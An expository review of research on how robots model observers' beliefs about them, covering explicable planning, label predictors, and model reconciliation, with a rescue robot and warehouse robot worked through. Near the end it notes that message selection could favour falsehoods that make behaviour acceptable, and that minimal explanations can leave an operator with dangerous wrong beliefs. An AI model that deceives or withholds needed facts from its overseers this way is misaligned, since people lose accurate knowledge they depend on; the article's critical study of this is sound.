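# How agents model what observers believe about them, and the cost of fidelity

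## What it means to model an observer's beliefs about oneself

An agent that acts in view of others can model what they believe about its goals, abilities, knowledge and next actions. People do this all the time. For example, a driver creeps forward at a junction to show other drivers that she means to go. Researchers in robotics and in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, have tried to give machines the same ability, mainly so that people around a robot can make sense of its behaviour. Their simplest models are learned predictions of whether a movement will look strange, and their most detailed are complete second versions of the robot's planning problem, written from the human's point of view. More detail is harder to obtain and use, and it is not obvious how often it is worth the effort.

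Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives an example that his group at Arizona State University has used repeatedly. A robot searches a damaged building for injured people while a human commander works with it from elsewhere. The two start with the same map. Inside, the robot finds debris blocking the shortest route and updates its map. The commander's map still shows the route open, so she expects the robot to take it. The robot can clear the debris and go the way she expects, which takes a lot of effort and is sometimes impossible. Or it can take the route that is now easiest and tell her about the blockage so that the detour makes sense to her.

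### The agent's model, the observer's model and the estimate

The robot plans with its own model, M_R, which contains the updated map and the robot's actions, action costs and goal. The commander has a model of the robot, M_h, in which the corridor is open. M_h is in her head, so the robot cannot access it and must work from an estimate, called the observer model.

The commander's wrong belief about the corridor is part of M_h, even though it may seem to be about the building and not the robot, because she expects the robot to plan as though the corridor were open. If she had known that the robot's map was newer than hers, the detour might have puzzled her less.

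Even a perfect copy of M_h could not replace M_R. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) calls M_R an executable model and M_h a model of expectation. The robot can carry out a plan that follows from M_R, whereas a plan that follows from M_h may run it into the rubble. The robot can use M_h to predict which plans will look normal to the observer, but it needs M_R to predict which plans will work.

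The difference between M_h and the robot's estimate of it is easier to overlook. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) treat understanding as a distance between the robot's model and the user's model of the robot, where zero means that the user understands the robot fully. But the robot can only compute the distance to its own estimate of the user's model. If it wrongly assumes that the commander has the new map, it will compute a distance of zero even though she is confused. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) acknowledges that the agent cannot access the real observer model, then uses one symbol for both the real model and the estimate to keep the notation simple. That is reasonable in a derivation, but judging how good the estimate is requires keeping the two separate.

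Modelling the commander's own goals is a separate task from modelling her beliefs about the robot. A robot that knows she wants a stretcher in the east wing can fetch one, or keep out of the way of whoever is fetching it, without knowing what she thinks the robot is doing. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023) separate the human's model of herself, the agent's model of her and her model of the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that records of how people themselves behave carry information about their own model but generally none about M_h, unless a person assumes that the robot is just like her.

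Modeling an observer's beliefs also takes more than knowing that she is watching, or even what she can see. A robot might know that the commander's cameras cover only the doorways, so two routes between the same doors look identical to her. Sreedharan and colleagues call this the observer's sensor model. It describes what evidence reaches her, but not how she interprets it.

### From labels to full planning models

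Kambhampati describes a spectrum of models that an agent might learn, from "fully causal specifications" to "correlational/shallow models". At the causal end, the robot has a full planning model, often written in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems). The model lists the facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal, the available actions and the cost of each action. It also specifies which facts must hold before each action and which facts the action changes. For example, "Move from P1 to P2" requires that the robot is at P1 and that the path is clear, and afterwards the robot is at P2. If the model has the corridor open, as the commander believes it to be, a planner using it returns the route she expects.

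In the simplest case, the robot has only a function that maps features of a step to a label, such as "understandable" or "not understandable". It learns this function from people's reactions to earlier behaviour, and the function need not include a map or a goal.

Either kind of model can predict whether a detour will look odd. The full planning model computes the expected route and measures how far the detour departs from it, while the label predictor generalises from past reactions. With the full model, the robot can also work out why the detour will look odd, because the model contains individual facts that the robot can change, which a bare label predictor lacks. If changing "corridor clear" to false makes the detour the expected route, the robot can trace the mismatch to that fact. It can find out what would change the commander's mind in the same way, by searching for the smallest set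 of corrections that would make its plan the one she expects.

This contrast is not absolute, because a robot can find messages that would change a person's mind without representing her beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a label predictor that takes a step and the messages the person has already received, and predicts whether the step will fit her expectations. The robot can use it to search for the set of messages that makes every step acceptable and takes the least effort to communicate. Its choice is only as good as its data on how people respond to such messages, and it still cannot identify which belief a message corrected.

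*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) proposes a compromise. An agent does not generally know which model its observer uses, so it assumes one with the same structure as its own. Both models are Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities, and they share the same variables but have different probabilities. The agent can then compare the two entry by entry and see which parts need explaining. This assumes that the observer thinks about the agent in the agent's own terms, and a commander who pictures a robot as a sort of dog with a camera does not. Persiani and Hellström reply that one can always merge two different models into a larger one and set the surplus parts to probability zero. That is formally correct, but somebody still has to know what the observer's different model contains.

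### Running the observer's inference

To simulate the commander, the robot also needs an account of how she gets from what she sees to what she believes. A common choice is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement)

The observer starts with how likely each goal seemed beforehand and shifts weight towards the goals that made the observed movement more likely. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) derives P(movement | goal) from the costs of plans. For each goal, it divides the minimum cost of a plan by the minimum cost of a plan that contains the steps observed so far. The resulting ratio, R, equals 1 when the observed steps add no cost and falls as they add more. The probability of the movement is proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ, the "temperature", sets how strongly the observer counts added cost against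 a goal.

An invented example shows why it matters whose map the calculation uses. Suppose the commander thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for the ward or the stairwell. The robot is heading for the ward, and it turns away from the blocked corridor. On her map, the ward is 10 steps away through the corridor and 20 by the turn the robot just made, so R = 10/20 = 0.5. The stairwell is 10 steps away in the direction of the turn, so R = 1. With τ = 0.25, the probabilities of the ward and the stairwell are in the ratio e^2 to e^4, so she puts about 88% on the stairwell.

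The same calculation gives a different result on the robot's map. The corridor is closed there, so the shortest route to the ward takes 20 steps and both ratios equal 1. The turn is then no evidence for either goal, and each gets a probability of 50%. A robot that simulated the commander with M_R would conclude that it had left her undecided, when it had nearly convinced her of the wrong goal. To avoid this error, the robot has to assess its plan inside the model that the observer uses to interpret it, as Persiani and Hellström require.

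The actions in that example had certain outcomes, but a Markov decision process (MDP) also allows uncertain ones. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward or cost for each step. It assumes that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Suppose each attempt to clear the debris costs the robot 5 and has a 70% chance of success, and the robot then has to walk 10 steps at a cost of 1 each. Clearing the debris costs 5/0.7 on average, or about 7, so this route costs about 17 in total, compared with 20 for the 20-step detour. The solution of an MDP is a policy, which gives an action for every state. In this example, the policy at the debris is to keep trying to clear it.

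In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only observations that depend on the state, not the state itself. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose smoke hides the corridor, and the robot assigns equal probability to the corridor being open or blocked. If a sensor that is right 80% of the time, whether the corridor is open or blocked, reads "blocked", the probability of a blockage rises to 80%. It may be worthwhile for the robot to take another reading before it commits to a course of action.

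In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the hidden part of the state can be what a person believes, with her questions and corrections as the observations. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses an interactive POMDP, an extension in which the hidden state includes other agents' models, to track how a person's mistaken beliefs about an agent change.

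### Counting the levels

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the underlying capacity to explain and predict what others do by ascribing goals, beliefs and desires to them. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) recounts a well-known test in which a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave. Another character then moves the object. A child who expects the first character to look in the old place has ascribed a false belief to that character.

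Such ascriptions can nest, and researchers call each level an order. If the commander thinks that the robot's goal is the ward, the commander is using first-order theory of mind. If the robot thinks that the commander thinks this, the robot is using second-order theory of mind. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky (2026), in *Theory of Mind through Partially Ordered Plans*, likewise class a robot's recognition of what a person intends as first-order. Further levels are possible, but Zahedi and colleagues note that people seldom reason through many of them, and that most existing systems avoid doing so too.

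Writers number the orders of belief differently. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses "first-order false belief" for another person's wrong belief about a plain fact. On this count, the commander's belief about the corridor is first-order, and the robot's belief about that belief is second-order. Someone who counts levels of theory of mind starts one level later and calls the robot's belief first-order. It is safest to spell out who believes what about whose belief. Here, an agent's second-order belief is its belief about what the observer believes about it.

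### Fidelity and cost

An observer model can fail by omitting or misstating something the observer believes, or by representing her beliefs correctly but drawing conclusions from them that she would not draw. Fidelity therefore refers both to how much of what the observer believes the model captures and to how closely its simulated reasoning follows hers. This division, like the division of costs below, is a working scheme for comparing very different systems, not a standard taxonomy.

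In the example of the ward and the stairwell, the robot needs to know the commander's temperature, τ, as well as her map. With the same map and the same turn, she gives the stairwell a probability of 88% if τ = 0.25, but 62% if τ = 1. A robot that guesses τ badly will therefore misjudge how far it has misled her. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most work on interpretable behaviour assumes perfectly rational people. Among the few exceptions are noisy-rational models, in which people favour better options without always choosing them. A tired commander monitoring six robots may not always find the best route on her own map, as an optimal planner would.

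A model can capture how observers reason without capturing what they believe, and the reverse is also possible. When people label a robot's behaviour, their labels reflect their actual reasoning, so a model that predicts the labels can reproduce their shortcuts while representing almost nothing of what they believe. A full planning model can represent their beliefs correctly but assume they reason in a way no human does. The spectrum from labels to planning models is therefore not a scale from low fidelity to high. Sometimes there is little more to model than a simple expectation. For a robot's physical motion, Sreedharan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people expect straight lines, without modelling their expectations explicitly.

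According to the same book, successful agents must "acquire, maintain and use" mental models, and each of these takes its own effort. Acquiring a model can take almost no effort. The rescue robot gets its observer model by keeping a copy of the map that both parties started with. On a factory floor, designers may be able to write the model down from established procedures. Without such procedures, they may have to collect judgements from people.

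Once the robot's map and the commander's map diverge, the robot has to keep track of both. Each time it discovers something, it must record that its own model has changed and that the commander's has not. Each time it reports to her, or she notices something on a camera, it must update its estimate of her model. Uncertainty quickly makes this harder, because k uncertain entries allow 2^k possible versions of her model, which is 1,024 versions for ten entries.

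An agent must repeat the planning computation for every decision. Persiani and Hellström's goal inference needs the cost of two optimal plans for every candidate goal. To score a ten-step plan after each step against five goals, a robot would have to solve 55 planning problems, even if it reused its solutions to the five that ignore the observed steps. Their method for describing a plan aloud also takes a lot of computation. It tries every combination of a given number of actions and keeps the one that would be most informative to the listener. Choosing three actions from a plan of 24, about the average length in one of their test domains, means comparing 2,024 combinations.

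A system can often reduce one of these requirements by increasing another. A label predictor tends to take a lot of work to train, because people must supply the labels, but little computation to use afterwards. A full planning model may take almost no work to acquire, as with the rescue robot, but then need new computation each time the robot decides where to go.

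## Labels: a rover and a warehouse robot that predict what observers find understandable

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that uses labels in place of a model of the observer's beliefs. The observer gives the robot its goal but may expect it to reach that goal differently. If she asks it to darken a room, she expects it to close the blinds or switch off the lights, but the robot may use the least battery power by standing in front of the window.

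Zhang and colleagues assume that M_h may differ from M_R in any respect. They have the robot learn how people react to plans instead of trying to reconstruct M_h. They take from psychology the idea that people make sense of a series of movements by finding a purpose for it, such as picking up a cup. An action is inexplicable to an observer who can find no purpose for it.

### The rover's plan, step by step

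The example is a rover on a grid of nine locations, numbered 0 to 8. It can move to an adjacent location, load a box, unload it in a storage area, and observe a location. Its goal is to put a box in the storage area and to observe two marked locations, one of which is location 0. The rover starts at location 5, the boxes are at locations 2 and 4, and the storage area is at location 3.

A person watches the rover and tags each action with the task it seems to serve, which can be "collect", "store" or "observe". She can give an action several tags or none. She sees the actions one at a time, so each tag reflects only what the rover has done so far. She also names the task she expects next.

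Before the rover moves, she sees the box at location 4 and expects the rover to collect it. The rover moves to location 4, and she tags the move "collect". It loads the box, and she tags that "collect" too. The rover is now next to the storage area, so she expects it to store the box. Instead it moves to location 1. This surprises her, but location 1 is on the way to location 0, which the rover has to observe, so she tags the move "observe". Then the rover goes back to location 4. She can see no reason for it to go back and forth, so she leaves the move untagged.

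Zhang and colleagues measure explicability as the share of actions with at least one tag. Three of these four actions have tags, so explicability is 0.75. They measure predictability as the share of actions at which the observer correctly named the next task. At each of the first two actions she expected "store", but the next task was "observe", so both count as failed predictions even though both actions have tags.

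The move to location 1 shows that this measure of explicability is lenient. The observer did not expect the move, but it counts in the rover's favour because she could find a purpose for it afterwards. That purpose does not have to be correct. If the rover were going to location 1 to test its wheels, she would still tag the move "observe", and the rover's score would be just as high.

### How much an odd step costs

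The robot looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_h)

where π_h is the plan that the observer expects and α sets how much the distance between the two plans matters. The robot knows the first term from M_R. It cannot compute the second, because π_h depends on M_h, so it uses the tags to estimate the distance. The simplest version takes the distance to be the share of actions without a tag, which is one minus the explicability.

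Suppose each action adds 1 to a plan's total. Plan A has eight actions, one of which would get no tag, so its distance is 1/8, or 0.125, and its total is 8 + 0.125α. Plan B has ten actions, all with tags, so its distance is 0 and its total is 10. Plan B has the lower total when α is greater than 16. At exactly 16, the totals are equal, so the designer treats two extra actions as an even trade for removing one untagged action from a plan of eight.

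Because the distance is the share of a plan's actions that are untagged, each untagged action counts for less in a longer plan. With α at 16, one untagged action adds 2 to the total of an eight-action plan but only 0.4 to that of a 40-action plan. Observers probably don't judge plans this way, since a person who sees a robot do something alarming is unlikely to be much reassured by 39 ordinary actions.

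Measuring distance as a share of the plan's actions also seems to reward padding. If the robot added two pointless actions to plan A and both got tags, the distance would fall from 1/8 to 1/10, and the longer plan would score better once α exceeded 80. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it unlikely to matter much, because people tag an action in context and will not keep finding purposes for pointless ones. The rover's move back to location 4 supports their view. However, the planner's tags come from a learned model of how people tag, and if that model wrongly tags some kinds of pointless action, a planner with a high α will tend to add them.

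### Learning the tags and planning with them

The imitation is a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence, taking into account how the labels depend on one another. For each action, the CRF receives a description of the action and of the resulting state of the world. For the rover's first move, this input includes the type of action (navigating), the rover's new location (location 4), and the positions of the boxes and the storage area. The 2015 version of the paper also suggests using the robot's motion and its distance from people as inputs. For example, a robot crossing a river might seem to swim or to pedal, depending on how it moves. The experiments used only the actions and states.

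Zhang and colleagues chose the simplest kind of CRF, a linear chain, which links each label directly only to its neighbours. They say it captures little of what happened earlier. This is a problem for the rover because a person recognises pointless back-and-forth movement by remembering where the rover has just been. They expected more general models to do better.

The robot can use the trained CRF to choose among plans it already has or to build a new one. To build one, it uses an adapted version of FastForward (FF), a planner that estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving a simplified version of the remaining problem. For each possible next state, the adapted planner appends this simplified solution to the actions chosen so far, uses the CRF to label the resulting plan, and combines the predicted explicability and predictability with the estimated cost. It then continues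 from the most promising state.

This reduces the computation needed for planning, because the robot plans only with M_R and never solves a second planning problem from the observer's side. However, the planner is not guaranteed to find the best compromise. It stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, and it bases its estimates on a simplified version of the remaining plan, which the robot may not be able to carry out.

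### Tests with simulated observers and with people

The first tests used rovers on a 4 × 4 grid, with a rule in place of a human observer. To make the rovers behave oddly, Zhang and colleagues gave them hidden goals, which were extra locations they had to visit without the observer knowing. If an action did not shorten the remaining plan for the public goal, the rule gave it no tag. Otherwise the tag depended mainly on which target was closest.

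Zhang and colleagues trained the CRF on 1,000 examples with one to three hidden goals, then tested it on 100 examples at a time, raising the maximum number of hidden goals from one to six. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, and accuracy did not fall much as hidden goals were added. They conclude that the method works whether M_R and M_h are similar or very different. But the range is wide enough that a plan with a true explicability of 0.6 could get a prediction anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

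Rough predictions can still identify better plans. In a second test, a CRF trained on 1,900 examples chose the best of 20 candidate plans for each of 50 public goals. Compared with random choice, which is a weak baseline, its choices were significantly more explicable at every level except the lowest, where the rovers behaved least oddly.

A third test compared the adapted planner with ordinary FF in six trials of 100 problems each, using only problems for which the CRF rated the explicability of FF's plan below 0.85. The adapted planner's plans scored significantly higher in every trial. Zhang and colleagues report that plans were about 10% longer in the runs that aimed for predictability. The average plan lengths they list range from 21.9 to 24.1 steps for FF and from 23.4 to 26.3 for the adapted planner, an increase of 6.5% across the six trials combined.

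This shows that a CRF can learn a tagging rule that its designers wrote. To see whether it could learn from people's tags, the team used a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift. People couldn't tell them from the light ones by sight, but the robot could by their markers. In one problem, the plan requiring the least effort was to leave a heavy block in place and put two light ones on top of it. The more explicable plan was to move the heavy block as well.

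The training set was 23 hand-labelled plans for towers of three blocks. The optimal plan was also the most explicable in all but four of the 23 problems. The team then swapped the names of the blocks in every possible way, producing about 15,000 examples. The extra examples teach the CRF that block names do not matter, but they add no human judgements.

For the test, 13 people recruited on campus watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks. One plan was cost-optimal and the other came from the adapted planner. Participants applied the only available tag, "building tower", to 77.8% of the actions in the cost-optimal plans and 97.3% of those in the adapted planner's plans. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the comprehensibility of the cost-optimal plans at 6.92 on average and that of the adapted planner's plans at 9.65. Both differences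 were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

This is a large effect from very little training data. It probably overstates the method's benefit in ordinary use, because the team chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The test was also narrower than the rover example. It had only one tag, so people were in effect answering yes or no and never had to decide which of several tasks an action served. In their later book on explainable planning, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the user studies in this paper as "limited".

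*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019) applied the method to a case where the observer also takes part. In a simulated disaster, a person with an old floor plan told a robot which of four locations to visit next, while the robot's sensors detected obstacles she could not see. After each of the robot's actions in training, the system asked whether the action made sense. The training data came from 34 runs on 16 problems, with more examples again created by swapping names.

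On four test problems, the new planner's joint plans for human and robot had an average explicability of 0.820, compared with 0.672 for FF and 0.811 for plans made with human participants. The new planner scored higher than FF on two of the problems and tied with it on the other two. Every human action in its joint plans counted as explicable, which raises the score. Zakershahrak and Zhang left it to later work to test whether such plans would save the person effort or reduce the robot's replanning.

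### A warehouse robot that chooses what to say

In all of these systems, the robot takes the observer's expectations as fixed and can only change what it does. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, used labels to predict how those expectations would shift if the robot told the observer something.

The warehouse robot carries packages from racks to a dispatch chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it must also take fragile boxes, marked with the code #013, for inspection. A new part-time employee sees the robot sometimes turn away from the chute and visit a spot on the warehouse floor, and she cannot tell why.

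The robot could tell her everything in M_R, but that would be far too much. It could instead ask which action puzzles her and give her the facts about that action, but this can also fail. If the robot is visiting the station to recharge, telling her that the station charges batteries will not help if she thinks its battery is full. Or she may have misread the code on an ordinary box and be puzzled that the robot goes straight to the chute. She then needs to hear about the box, although the action she points to is the delivery.

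Sreedharan and colleagues instead have the robot choose its messages with a labelling function. It takes a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) and the messages she has already received, and returns 1 if she would find the transition understandable and 0 if not. For a given run, the robot then looks for the set of messages with the lowest value of

cost of the messages + α × number of transitions that still look odd

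Suppose each message carries a penalty of 1 and the visit to the station is the only odd transition. Saying nothing carries a penalty of α. Telling the employee both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection carries a penalty of 2. If the inspection rule is enough by itself, stating only that rule carries a penalty of 1 and is the best choice whenever α is greater than 1. With seven possible messages, the robot can compare all 128 sets in almost no time, because for each set it only has to look up a label for every transition in the run. But each further message doubles the number of sets, so 20 messages would give more than a million.

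The method assumes that the order of the messages does not matter, which Sreedharan and colleagues think is easily met because the messages are facts about the robot's model. It also assumes that the people who supply the labels and the eventual user have similar models of the robot. The published version adds that the robot must view the task in at least as much detail as the user, and that the two must share some vocabulary. The function evaluates each transition by itself, so it fits an observer who considers only the current state and not what the robot did earlier.

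These simplifications make the training data easier to collect. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that training the rover's CRF on a balanced mix of understandable and odd plans would require sampling evenly from all possible plans, and that there is no obvious way to do this. For the warehouse robot, people need to label only what the robot would do anyway, after receiving different sets of messages. But the robot then learns nothing about how people would react to other routes, so it can use the labels to choose what to say, with little help in choosing where to go.

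### Simulated users and 45 online workers

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, using the warehouse and two standard test problems: a taxi that picks up passengers and a robot that moves through four rooms. They made each simulated user by changing three randomly chosen parameters in the robot's MDP, such as a goal location or the chance of slipping. Each message set one parameter back to its true value. The simulated user then labelled a transition odd if the action was not the best one in the corrected model, or if that model ruled out the result.

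They trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through yes/no questions, on these labels. They ran 20 tests for each problem, with 900 training and 100 test examples in the warehouse and the four rooms. For the taxi they had only about 220 training examples, because they had to solve a new planning problem for each set of messages. They concluded from the test accuracies that even a simple tree could easily learn how messages change labels.

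To test whether people respond to the same message consistently enough for their responses to be learned, the team recruited 45 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the version they saw, the robot had a full battery and was carrying a fragile box, so it had to visit the station for an inspection. The workers first learned four facts, including that the robot goes to the station when its battery is low and that it has to take the shortest route. They took a short test on these facts and then labelled eight runs. They saw the first run without a message and received one of the seven messages, in random order, before each of the others.

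The researchers removed the data from seven workers who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the labels from the other 38 scored an average of 0.935 in tenfold cross-validation, which repeats the training ten times, each time using nine-tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because only about 7% of the labels in a separate random test set were "odd". A model that called every transition understandable would have been right about 93% of the time and would never have prompted the robot to say anything.

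The paper also reports a precision of 0.9637 and a recall of 0.9568 on this test set, but does not specify which label they refer to. If they refer to "understandable", then out of 1,000 transitions, of which 930 would be understandable and 70 odd, the recall means the tree would recognise 890 of the understandable ones. The precision means it would also label about 33 odd transitions understandable, and so miss nearly half of the odd ones. If the figures refer to "odd", the tree was right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a cross-validation score of 0.935. They could also be averages over both labels, in which case the tree did somewhat better than always answering "understandable".

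The tree's individual predictions are better evidence that it learned something useful. It predicted that people would find the visit to the station odd if they received no messages, and understandable if they knew that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. It also predicted that the inspection rule alone would be enough. Presumably people who hear the rule and see the robot visit the station infer that the box is fragile. A calculation from a known M_h that only replaces wrong facts with right ones would have included both messages, so here the labels reflected a human inference that the more detailed method leaves out.

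The tree also predicted that people would accept the robot's slips without an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues had few examples of workers who saw a slip before hearing that slips were possible, but most of those workers accepted it. The researchers suggest that a slip did little harm, since the robot stayed on its path.

There were few labels for the number of cases they had to cover. A worker cannot unlearn a message, so each one labelled runs under only eight of the 128 possible sets of messages, starting with none and adding one at a time until they had all seven. The 38 workers each saw one of the 35 possible sets of three messages, an average of just over one worker per set. The tree's predictions for the remaining cases relied on the assumption that messages work in much the same way in different combinations.

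The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of repeated viewing. By the time workers had received five messages, they had seen five earlier runs, and some may have stopped labelling the visit as odd because they had got used to it. The random order of the messages helps to show that one message did more than another, but it cannot show how much of the overall change was due to the messages.

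### When labels fail

Two employees can call the same visit odd for different reasons. One doesn't know the inspection rule, while the other knows it but thinks the box is sturdy, so telling the second one the rule doesn't help. Their labels are identical, so the robot can tell them apart only by trying messages and seeing which one works. The rover's tags at least show what the observer thought each tagged action was for, but not why she found no purpose for an untagged one.

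Labels are also hard to reuse for a different task, which needs its own set of tags and new people to apply them. They can generalise within a task, since the block-building robot coped with towers of up to five blocks after training on towers of three. The warehouse tree was even more specialised. Nothing in the warehouse moved except the robot, so the researchers described each transition mainly by the robot's current and previous coordinates. If the company moved the docking station to the other side of the building, most of what the tree had learned would be wrong, and someone would have to pay for new labels. In a full planning model, the same change would mean editing one fact. A language model might supply labels more cheaply than people do, if its judgements match theirs.

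Labels also go out of date as observers gain experience. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to be less surprised by odd behaviour each time they see it, and they model this by multiplying the weight of the surprise by a factor below 1 at each repetition. With a factor of 0.9, ten occurrences together count as about 6.5 first-time surprises. The factor is assumed rather than measured, but if the effect is real, a robot trained on newcomers' reactions will keep explaining behaviour that no longer surprises experienced observers.

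The most serious problem arises when an observer differs from the people who supplied the labels. The warehouse study hardly tested this, because the researchers taught all the workers the same facts and then removed those who did not find the first run odd. The seven they removed may not have been paying attention. The researchers seem to suspect this, since they say that people with a stake in the robot's success would give fewer such answers. But the seven may instead have had a different idea of what the robot was doing, in which case the study removed the people for whom the method would fail.

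Sreedharan and colleagues propose sorting users into groups and training a separate labeller for each. The robot would treat a new user's group as the hidden state of a POMDP and infer it from her reactions. This seems sensible, but every group needs its own labels. They also suggest a sequence model for observers who remember what the robot did earlier. One such model, a CRF, predicted the labels with 80% accuracy in a version of the warehouse where the human expected the robot to visit two places.

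The search for messages also doesn't test whether they are true. It selects whatever will make people accept the robot's behaviour, and a falsehood may do that more easily than the facts. Sreedharan and colleagues call the resemblance between explaining and lying "troubling". A designer can avoid the problem by allowing only true messages, as they did, but the labels alone don't rule out false ones.

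Sreedharan and colleagues argue that learning M_h itself may be impossible, because the user may be unable to produce examples of the behaviour it implies. The new employee can say that a detour surprises her without being able to say what the robot should have done. Even if the robot learned a detailed model from her reactions, she might not think in the terms that model uses. The robot could instead start with a range of possible models, but then it would have to ask her many questions or tell her enough to cover every possibility.

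This reply is strong for the warehouse, where the robot doesn't know what the employee initially believes about it. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) likewise describes acquiring models of people as perhaps the hardest obstacle to building robots that work with people as teammates. The reply is much weaker where the robot already knows what the observer was told, such as when both start with the same map.

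## A full planning model: a search-and-rescue robot and its commander

The rescue robot has a copy of the commander's map, so it can predict the route she expects by running a planner on its estimate of M_h, rather than guessing her expectations from labels. It can then compare that route with its own and either do what she expects or explain why it is doing something else.

### Measuring the distance to the expected plan

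One way to compare two plans is by their cost in M_h. On the commander's map, the corridor route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 20, so the detour looks 10 steps too long. Cost is less useful when she thinks a plan is impossible. A route through a gap in a collapsed wall has infinite cost on her map, as does every other plan with a step she thinks cannot work.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compared the contents of the plans instead, using three distances. The action distance is the share of all distinct actions across the two plans that appear in only one of them. The causal link distance is the same share for pairs of consecutive actions in which the first makes the second possible. The state distance is the share of facts that differ between the two plans after each step, averaged over the steps.

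One of their examples shows why they needed more than one measure. A self-driving car changes lanes by edging left three times and then switching on its left indicator, but people expect the indicator first. The two plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. If the only facts in a state are the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the plans' states share no facts after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the state distance is 0.75. State distance has a weakness too, because one extra harmless action at the start can leave a plan a step behind the expected one until the end.

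Kulkarni and colleagues used people's ratings to work out how much each distance matters. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not, which produced 159 scores. The researchers then fitted several regression models to predict a plan's score from its three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its R² was 0.90, so it accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. For a delivery robot that carries drinks and electronic devices, the R² was 0.75, based on 40 scores. A linear model's R² values were only 0.54 and 0.31, respectively.

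The high figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated them after training and describe no separate test data for them, and a random forest can closely fit a few dozen plans without learning much that applies to others. Their tests on new problems are better evidence. A planner used the regression to look for plans with high predicted scores, and ten people scored the results for 13 new driving problems. On average, they scored the explicable plan higher than the lowest-cost plan in all 13, though it had a higher cost in seven and the same cost in six. Nine people also gave the delivery robot's explicable plans higher scores on eight problems, but those plans required separate trips so that drinks could not spill on the devices.

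The search takes more work than ordinary planning because a plan's score can fall as the plan grows. For example, a car that turns left and parks has done nothing odd until it switches on its indicator in the parking space. The planner therefore searches all loop-free plans up to a cost limit, instead of stopping at the first one that reaches the goal.

To get M_h for the car, the team asked the drivers eight questions about how it should behave. A designer wrote the majority's answers into the model and left out two questions on which opinion was divided. Sixteen of the 20 drivers said the car should stay in the centre of its lane unless changing lanes, so on that point M_h was wrong for the other four. In the published tally for four-way stops, 15 drivers wanted the car to wait until the intersection was clear and five wanted it to take its turn, but according to the text, the designer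 followed the second answer. Unless either the tally or the text is a misprint, M_h contained a rule that most drivers had rejected.

### Correcting the commander's map

When conforming to the commander's expectations would worsen the plan too much, the robot can keep its own plan and correct the commander's beliefs that make it look wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) named this process model reconciliation and showed how to compute it.

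The robot begins with its best plan according to M_R. It lists every entry on which M_R and its estimate of M_h differ. An entry can be a fact about the starting situation, part of the goal, or a condition, effect or cost of an action. The robot then tests sets of corrections to its estimate, starting with none, then one at a time, then pairs, and runs a planner on each resulting model. It stops at the first set under which no plan has a lower cost than its own, because its plan is then one the commander would expect.

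Suppose there are three differences. The commander thinks that the main corridor, a side passage and the door of a storeroom are all open, but rubble that the robot cannot move has blocked all three. On her map the robot could reach the ward in 10 steps through the corridor or 14 through the side passage. The robot plans to take the 20-step detour. Three differences make eight possible sets of corrections:

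| What the robot corrects | Route she then expects | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | corridor | 10 |
| corridor | side passage | 14 |
| side passage | corridor | 10 |
| storeroom | corridor | 10 |
| corridor and side passage | detour | 20 |
| corridor and storeroom | side passage | 14 |
| side passage and storeroom | corridor | 10 |
| all three | detour | 20 |

The smallest set that works is the corridor and the side passage. Chakraborti and colleagues call such a set a minimally complete explanation. If the robot told her only about the corridor, the route she had in mind, she would wonder why it did not use the side passage.

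Every correction has to bring the estimate closer to M_R, so the robot can only tell the commander things it believes. But she still thinks the storeroom is open. That doesn't harm her understanding of this plan, but it could do a lot of harm if she later sends a firefighter there. Chakraborti and colleagues compare leaving such errors uncorrected to a doctor explaining less to patients than to other doctors. The search minimises what the robot has to tell her for her to accept the plan, which can be much less than she needs to know to do her job.

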